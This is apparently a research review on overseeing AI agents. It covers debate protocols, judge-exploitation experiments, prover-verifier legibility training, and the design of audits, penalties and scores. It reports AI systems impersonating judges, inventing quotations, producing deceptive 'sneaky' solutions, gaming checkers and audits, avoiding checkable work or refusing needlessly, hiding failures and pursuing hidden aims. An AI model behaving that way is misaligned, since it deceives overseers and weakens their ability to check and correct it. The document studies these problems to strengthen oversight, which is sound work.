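Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. A prover gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into claims. An estimator says how likely the answer and each claim are to be true. The prover picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. At the last level, a human judges the claim. In each round the prover receives

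$$\text{reward} = \text{weight} \times g \times (\text{new} - \text{old})$$

"Old" is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion. "New" is the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims underneath or, in the last round, the human's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false). The prover sets *g* to 1 if it thinks the old probability was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The estimator loses what the prover gains. The prover also gets a starting reward, which is higher on average when the estimator considers the prover's answer more likely.

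Suppose an argument has ten steps, exactly one is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 90%. If the prover picks a step and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 if the step is right and loses 0.9 if it is wrong. Nine of the ten steps are right, so its average gain is zero. Saying that 90% is too high also gains zero on average. The prover gets no starting reward either, because the estimator has rejected its answer. The prover therefore gains nothing on average from obfuscation, even though the estimator never finds the error.

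The general proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator, using not too much more computation, that limits the prover's average reward to at most

$$\frac{\text{chance that the prover's answer is right}}{\rho^{L+1}} + \eta$$

*L* is the number of levels. The estimator can make η smaller by using more computation. An honest prover that knows the answer to every claim and whose argument is stable can earn at least 1/ρ^(*L*+1) on average against any estimator.

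The number ρ measures stability. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a ten-step chain where every step must hold, a 10% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 10.

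The stability assumption is necessary because the estimator can also underrate a true argument. Even if all ten steps are right, the estimator can reject the conclusion and rate each step at 90%. The prover can expose this, but gains only 0.1, or about 0.001 with a 1,000-step chain. The protocol can't distinguish delicate true arguments from delicate false ones, so it rejects both. An honest bridge engineer would have to find a less delicate argument, perhaps one based on many overlapping tests, so that no single mistake could overturn the conclusion.

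The first version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. In the corrected version, dated July 2026, the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of claims at each step of the breakdown. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion. An estimator might need much less computation than the bound allows, but the guarantee is practical only for arguments that split into a few claims at a time. It is also not yet known whether language models trained this way would learn the honest strategy.

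### Do judges decide better after a debate?

The recent experiments below use debates short enough for the judge to read in full. They show how much an opponent helps the judge, but not how well debate works against obfuscated arguments. The opponent may add little when the debaters have no information hidden from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in this case, debate does not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly.

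*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. A strong model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its answers, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, where adding a critic made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

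Debate may help people more than it helps weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it did not rise when a single AI argued for one statement. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

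So people still chose wrongly more than four times in ten, and debaters can exploit judges' weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, although training would also select for arguments that sway the judge.

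### Training models to debate

Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a training method by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the model's reward was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

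Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Debate prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate but fell without it. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

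However, the critic is also penalized only for detected errors, so it can make false accusations without penalty when the judge believes them. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Telling the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions made no difference to what it eventually learned. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable again. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

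Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. Adding a critic made the judge harder to exploit, but selecting better critiques had no further measurable benefit. A round of rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

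### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also reward a model for making its work easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large model to solve grade-school mathematics problems and a small model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were right. The large model earned the most reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role, and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" role. The researchers trained the verifier on both kinds of solution, trained the large model against the improved verifier, and repeated the cycle.

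As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful solutions, so a small model can stand in for a human reader to some extent. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, which means the same process produced a more capable deceiver. The helpful role stayed honest because, unlike in the training of Wen's models, a wrong solution always received a lower reward than a right one, however convincing it was.

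Training for legibility reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. The helpful model's accuracy was between that model's and the original's, and later rounds of training closed part of the gap. Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which the solver wrote short numbered steps and no verifier was trained. The numbered format alone did not protect the judge, since accuracy peaked lower than in their baseline and then fell faster.

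Kirchner and colleagues needed correct answers to train both models, so developers can't apply their method directly to work that nobody can check. They would have to train on problems with known answers and hope that the model keeps writing clearly and honestly on the rest.

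## Designing audits and scores that do not reward avoidance

An overseer who can't check every piece of work still decides how large each penalty is, which work to audit and who chooses the tasks. These decisions largely determine whether an agent gains more from working carefully or from avoiding checkable work.

### Penalties that rise as detection falls

The agent in the earlier example can choose between two tasks, each paying 1. It gets task A wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. It gets task B wrong 30% of the time, and reviewers catch 10% of those errors. With a penalty of 5 for any caught error, the agent picks B. If the overseer divides that penalty by each task's detection probability, a caught error costs about 5.6 on A and 50 on B. Each error, caught or not, then costs the agent an average of 5 on either task, so A is worth 0.5, B is worth −0.5, and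 the agent switches back to A.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace this way of thinking to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled crime as a choice in which the offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies it to an AI agent that gains *V* when a bad proposal gets through and loses *L* when an audit exposes it. If a misleading report costs as much to write as an honest one, misreporting doesn't pay as long as

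$$L \ge \frac{1-p}{p}\,V$$

where *p* is the chance of exposure. At a 50% chance the penalty only has to equal the gain. At 10% it has to be nine times the gain, and at 0.1% it has to be 999 times.

| Penalty scheme | Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for both | 5 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Divided by the true detection probability | 5.6 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
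| Divided, but the overseer thinks reviewers catch 40% of errors on B | 5.6 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Divided, then capped at 10 | 5.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Divided, then both shrunk to fit under the cap | 1.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

If the penalty on A is 5.6, the agent prefers A only while the penalty on B is above about 17. An overseer will set B's penalty too low if they badly overestimate detection on B or have to keep penalties under 10. An overseer with that cap can restore the ranking by shrinking both penalties in proportion. But the average penalty for a true error is then only 1, so the agent has a fifth of the incentive to take care, and it will do B whenever A runs out.

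If reviewers never catch an error, no penalty helps, however large. If they catch 1% of errors, the scaled penalty on B is 500, and the agent incurs it on only 0.3% of tasks. A training batch of 200 such tasks has a 55% chance of containing no penalty at all, so the training signal is rare but very large when it occurs. Large penalties also magnify the effect of false alarms. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of sound work, a penalty of 50 reduces the average reward of an agent that makes no errors by half.

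Heavy penalties can weaken the auditing too. Agarwal and colleagues model a solver that gains *g* by cutting corners and an auditor that decides whether to check. Let *P* be the difference in the solver's reward between passing and getting caught. The auditor earns *c* for a catch, pays *k* for each audit and loses *f* for accusing sound work. In the equilibrium of the simplest version,

$$\text{audit rate} = \frac{g}{P}, \qquad \text{share of sound work} = \frac{c-k}{c+f}$$

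Suppose *g* is 1, *c* is 10, *k* is 1 and *f* is 2. Raising *P* from 5 to 50 cuts the audit rate from 20% to 2%, and the share of sound work stays at 75% because the less frequent audits fully offset the harsher penalty. Agarwal and colleagues note that this equilibrium is generally not stable, so a real pair of models may not settle there. An overseer can avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate in advance, which keeps the auditor from cutting back when catches become rare.

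### Auditing a random sample of everything

With a fixed random audit, the overseer also doesn't need to know how often users notice mistakes. Suppose experts re-examine 5% of all tasks, including those that nobody complained about, and only the errors they find count against the agent. If the experts spot every error in those tasks, the overseer can set the penalty for each one at 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100, and A and B are again worth 0.5 and −0.5. Complaints can still lead to repairs, but if they also lowered the score, an error on A would again reduce the agent's expected score more than an error on B.

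The same audits can estimate how many errors users don't report. Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 tasks in a month and users report 100 genuine errors. Experts check 400 random tasks and find 24 errors, or 6%. The 95% interval runs from about 4% to 9%, so the agent probably made between 400 and 900 errors, of which users reported between 11% and 25%.

For a margin of error *m* around an error rate *e*, the number of audits is roughly

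$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,e(1-e)}{m^2}$$

Estimating an error rate of 6% to within two percentage points takes about 540 audits, and estimating it to within one point takes about 2,170. If each audit takes an hour, 2,170 audits are more than a year's work for one person. Showing that disasters are rare takes even more audits. When experts find nothing wrong in *n* tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so it takes 3,000 clean audits to show that fewer than one task in a thousand goes badly wrong.

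A plain random sample also reveals little about uncommon work. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks are of type B, a sample of 400 will contain about 40 of them, and a measured error rate of 30% will have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Auditing 200 tasks of each type cuts that margin to about 6 points. To get the overall error rate, the overseer then has to weight each type's rate by its share of the work.

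Overseers can direct more audits at suspicious work as long as everything else keeps some chance of an audit. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues propose a rule that sends every low-confidence decision to an expert and spot-checks the rest with a small fixed probability. The rule weights each error it finds by one divided by the decision's chance of being audited, so an error found at a spot-check rate of 5% counts as 20. It uses these weighted counts to adjust the confidence cutoff so that the share of errors escaping review stays near a chosen target. This guarantee holds even if the AI system adapts to past audits.

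In a test on responses to unsafe requests, the share of escaped errors stayed close to the target on one dataset, but two of the three versions of the method slightly exceeded it on another. The proof assumes that the expert is always right, and its guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a spot-check rate of 5% and a step size of 0.05 for moving the cutoff, the proof limits the gap between the target and the result to 40 divided by the number of errors. That limit is one percentage point for 4,000 errors, but 100 percentage points for 40 errors, which guarantees nothing.

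Spot checks matter because an agent can learn which work gets audited. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a verifier mostly tested the parts of a question that a model had rated as important. A simulated agent that maximized its score rated 36.9% of the parts as having zero importance. When the verifier reserved 10% of the same audit budget for checks that ignored the ratings, about 98% of the ratings were truthful.

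Low confidence can also be a poor guide to where the errors are. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculates what happens when nine AI workers vote on a yes-or-no question and a verifier checks about a quarter of the verdicts. In 10% of cases, all nine workers rely on the same misleading evidence.

| Chance that misleading evidence makes a worker wrong | Wrong verdicts, checking close votes | Wrong verdicts, checking at random |
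|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.4% |

In the second row, the workers are often unanimously wrong, so checking close votes misses the worst cases. Choosing checks by their expected benefit does better than either method, at 6.7%, but the overseer has to know the error rates first. Krishnamaneni suggests estimating them from a sample of cases with trusted answers. These are exact calculations for an invented system, so they show that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does.

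The theory of optimal audits doesn't yet cover the conditions in which most AI oversight happens. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient audit policies against agents that respond strategically, but leaves noisy and partial verification as open problems. Random audits also fail if the experts can't find the errors, which is the problem that long arguments cause in AI debate.

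### Taking away the choice of task

Audits can drive people away from checkable work. Public officials in Chile often have some choice between buying through an auction and buying directly from a supplier. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024) compared cases just above and just below a cutoff to study how audits affected this choice. Audits reduced the use of auctions and made small, local and incumbent firms more likely to win contracts. Auditors ran more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and detected twice as many infractions in the auctions.

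A 2023 version of the paper adds that procurement officers thought a detected infraction had severe consequences. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers write that the shift went against the goals of the rules the audits were meant to enforce. The study gives clearer evidence of substitution than the police or court cases because the researchers measured both the difference in scrutiny and the move away from the more heavily checked procedure.

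One remedy is to score the share of checked steps that fail. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of a recorded infraction. A 30-step auction then averages 0.6 infractions and a 12-step direct contract averages 0.24, but the average share is 2% for both. Officials could still lower the share by adding trivial steps.

A firmer remedy is to have a dispatcher assign A and B tasks at random, so the agent can't improve its record by moving to B. If agents need some freedom to choose, the overseer can score them as if they had done the mix they were assigned. Suppose an agent is assigned 80 A tasks and 20 B tasks, but does only 40 of the A tasks and replaces the rest with 40 extra B tasks. Its recorded error rate is 5.4%, but weighting each task's error rate by the assigned mix gives 7.8%. The overseer counts the 40 skipped A tasks separately, as omissions.

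Assigning tasks makes no use of what agents know about their own abilities, so a dispatcher might let each agent hand back a limited number of tasks. Assignment also fails if the agent can change how it does a task or what the task is called, as Chinese judges did when they mediated cases or moved them between procedures. The overseer therefore has to classify the work when it is assigned, before the agent can relabel it.

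### Charging for work left undone

An agent that can't change tasks may still decline them. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong answer −λ and a refusal −*c*. The agent then does best to answer when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{\lambda-c}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ at 4 and no penalty for refusing, the agent answers only when it is more than 80% sure. A penalty of 1 for refusing lowers that threshold to 60%, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to zero, so the agent always guesses. The penalty for refusing should therefore match the harm done by leaving the question unanswered, which may be small if another agent can take over. It should be zero when the request is dangerous.

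A poorly chosen reward for abstaining can ruin a training run. When Agarwal and colleagues gave a coding model trained alone a positive reward for abstaining, it ended up abstaining on nearly everything. In their main experiment, they instead trained the model alongside an auditor that wrote tests to expose bugs. After each round, a controller chose new rewards for both models based on their results on separate problems. Wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses, while with fixed rewards they ended at about 60%.

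On a fresh set of problems, 57% of the adaptively trained model's responses were wrong programs, compared with 84% for a model trained with a fixed reward for correctness. But the adaptively trained model also solved fewer problems, because it abstained much more often. An overseer who counted only wrong programs would have missed this difference. Each method had only one training run, so the exact differences may not repeat.

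To penalize harmful omissions, the overseer has to find them. A police department can give more weight to complaints from victims, alongside those from suspects. For an AI agent, the overseer can give a random sample of refused tasks to an expert or another model. If 60 of 100 refused tasks turn out to be harmless and within the agent's ability, most of its refusals are avoidance. This takes more work than auditing finished tasks, since the expert or model has to attempt each task from the start.

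An agent can skip work without openly refusing it. A coding agent that reviews a program may not mention a security flaw, and nobody will know that it declined to look. The overseer can plant flaws and count how many the agent reports, but this works only while the planted flaws resemble real ones.

### Paying for evidence

An agent can also avoid risk by saying that its work is correct and leaving others to prove otherwise. The overseer can reward that assertion less than an answer with evidence that a program can test. *Honesty Is a Race* gives limits for the difference. The average reward for offering evidence, including failed attempts, has to be higher than the reward for the assertion. But if it is too much higher, the model starts to report bugs in working programs. Starting with a generous reward for evidence and reducing it later can help the model get through the early stage, when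 its evidence often fails.

These limits depend on the quality of the checker. Suppose the reward for valid evidence is set so that presenting evidence scores, on average, 1.2 times as much as a bare assertion. If the checker starts rejecting a fifth of the evidence it should accept, the ratio falls to 0.96, and the bare assertion scores higher. A checker that is too strict can therefore teach a model to stop offering evidence.

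Checkers that reject good work are common. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software problems. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because their tests could reject valid solutions. A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks selected after this review still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. One exploit got a perfect score without solving anything, because the agent could alter the environment in which the tests ran.

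AI-written checkers could cover more kinds of work, but they have the same bias. In *Veritas*, coding agents wrote checkers without seeing any solutions, and most of the mistakes made by the checkers that ran were rejections of correct work. The overseer should therefore test a checker on known good answers as well as known bad ones before using it to set rewards.

Somebody also has to decide which claims a program can settle, and language models do this badly. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether a fixed procedure could check each of a set of rules. For example, a program can tell whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three days, but not whether the conflict was important enough to disclose. On rules for a working AI agent, the models wrongly said that a program could check 29% to 71% of the rules that needed judgment. A system that relied on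 those answers would never send the misclassified rules to a person. The percentages are rough because the set had only 24 rules that needed judgment and another language model supplied the reference answers.

Rewarding each piece of evidence separately encourages agents to pad their answers. Zhang and colleagues considered a bonus for every factor that a model reported and the verifier then checked. If a factor has no influence, the penalty for rating it at *x* is *x*² when the verifier checks it, so a bonus of 0.25 gives the model a net gain for any rating between 0 and 0.5. The simulated agent stopped hiding real influences and began to invent false ones. Rewarding the answer as a whole avoids this, but the overseer then has to judge whether the evidence covers everything that matters.

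This approach also undervalues work that can't produce such evidence. If a proved bug scores much higher than a sound design, an agent with a choice will look for bugs. Debate may make more claims testable, but the overseer must rely on random audits for the remaining work.

### A discount for errors the agent reports

An agent is often best placed to notice its own mistakes. As with protected reporting in aviation, the overseer can reduce the penalty for an error that the agent reports before anybody finds it. Suppose the penalty on task B is 50 and reviewers catch 10% of errors, so the expected penalty for hiding one is 5. If the penalty for a reported error is 3, the agent does better by reporting. But it then has less reason to take care, because avoiding an error spares it a penalty of only 3 instead of 5. Ideally, the overseer would set the penalty for a reported error just below the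 expected penalty for hiding it, which again requires a good estimate of the detection probability.

An agent can exploit the reduced penalty for errors it warns about by warning that every answer might be wrong. On 100 B tasks with 30 errors, blanket warnings would cut its average penalty from 150 to 90. The overseer can prevent this by adding a penalty of 1 for each warning about a correct answer. If the agent thinks an answer has a probability *x* of being wrong, its average penalty is then 3*x* + (1 − *x*) with a warning and 5*x* without one, so a warning lowers the penalty only when *x* is above a third. Requiring the agent to name the mistake would make vague warnings even less useful.

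An agent could also confess to trivial mistakes and hide serious ones. Auditors can detect this by comparing the errors it reported with the errors it didn't. If confessing earned a positive reward, the agent could gain by making mistakes and then admitting them, so a reported error should always lower the agent's score at least a little.

Leaving honesty out of the reward is risky even when nothing penalizes honesty. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small model on puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to admit failure, but this training rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

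The average rate at which the model admitted failure barely changed, from 68% before training to 63% after, so the reward hadn't systematically taught the model to hide its failures. But how honest the model became in any one run depended largely on chance. In the most extreme of eight tests, ten runs that continued from the same halfway point ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed puzzles halved the spread between runs, though the small model solved fewer puzzles.

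In separate coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding admissions could increase them while the model still made some, but could not bring them back once they had disappeared. A discount for self-reports should therefore start early in training. Runs differed less in some other model families, so an overseer has to measure admissions for each model and can't assume that one good run will repeat.

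A larger model showed a more consistent decline in reporting. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents and rewarded only the team's results. In safety tests throughout training, the agents nearly always refused to take part in harmful acts, but they became less likely to report a planned takeover or cyberattack to people outside the team. In a third scenario, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers suspect that reporting fell because it was never rewarded, but they didn't test this.

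Developers can also train models directly to admit what they did wrong. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained a model on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, wrongly half the time, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. Afterwards the model was much more likely to admit, when asked, that it had instructions to pursue a hidden aim. This gave overseers better information, but the model still pursued the aim as before.

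### Signs that an agent is avoiding checks

The table shows invented figures for an AI agent before and after its developer began penalizing it for errors that users flagged. In each period, experts audited 500 randomly chosen tasks.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged by users, per 1,000 tasks | 30 | 12 |
| Errors found in the 500 audited tasks | 30 | 33 |
| Audited errors that users had also flagged | 15 | 6 |
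| Audited errors that the agent had reported itself | 12 | 5 |
| Checkable tasks, as a share of completed tasks | 80% | 55% |
| Tasks the agent declined | 2% | 9% |
| Declined tasks that another agent could do | 20% | 60% |
| Answers that came with testable evidence | 70% | 45% |

Flagged errors fell by 60%, but the audits found about as many errors as before. Users had caught half of the audited errors in the first period and 18% in the second, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. This widening gap between flagged and audited errors is the most direct warning, because it shows that a larger share of mistakes now goes unpenalized. The task mix suggests that substitution is part of the reason, and the agent is also declining more work that it could probably do.

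Each measure can change for reasons other than avoidance. Customers may have asked for fewer checkable tasks, so the overseer should compare the tasks offered with the tasks completed. A higher refusal rate may be right if more requests were dangerous. If the mix of tasks has changed, the overseer has to compare audited errors within each type of task, since an agent could become more careful at every type and still make more errors overall by moving to harder work.

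Training an agent against a monitor's flags can remove the visible signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour itself. The overseer should therefore keep at least some of these measures out of the reward, and the experts or tests used for them should be different from those that set the agent's score. The audits should also start before the penalty does, to provide a baseline. Without the first column of the table, the developer would know that the agent got 33 of 500 tasks wrong, but not that the penalty had failed to reduce its errors.
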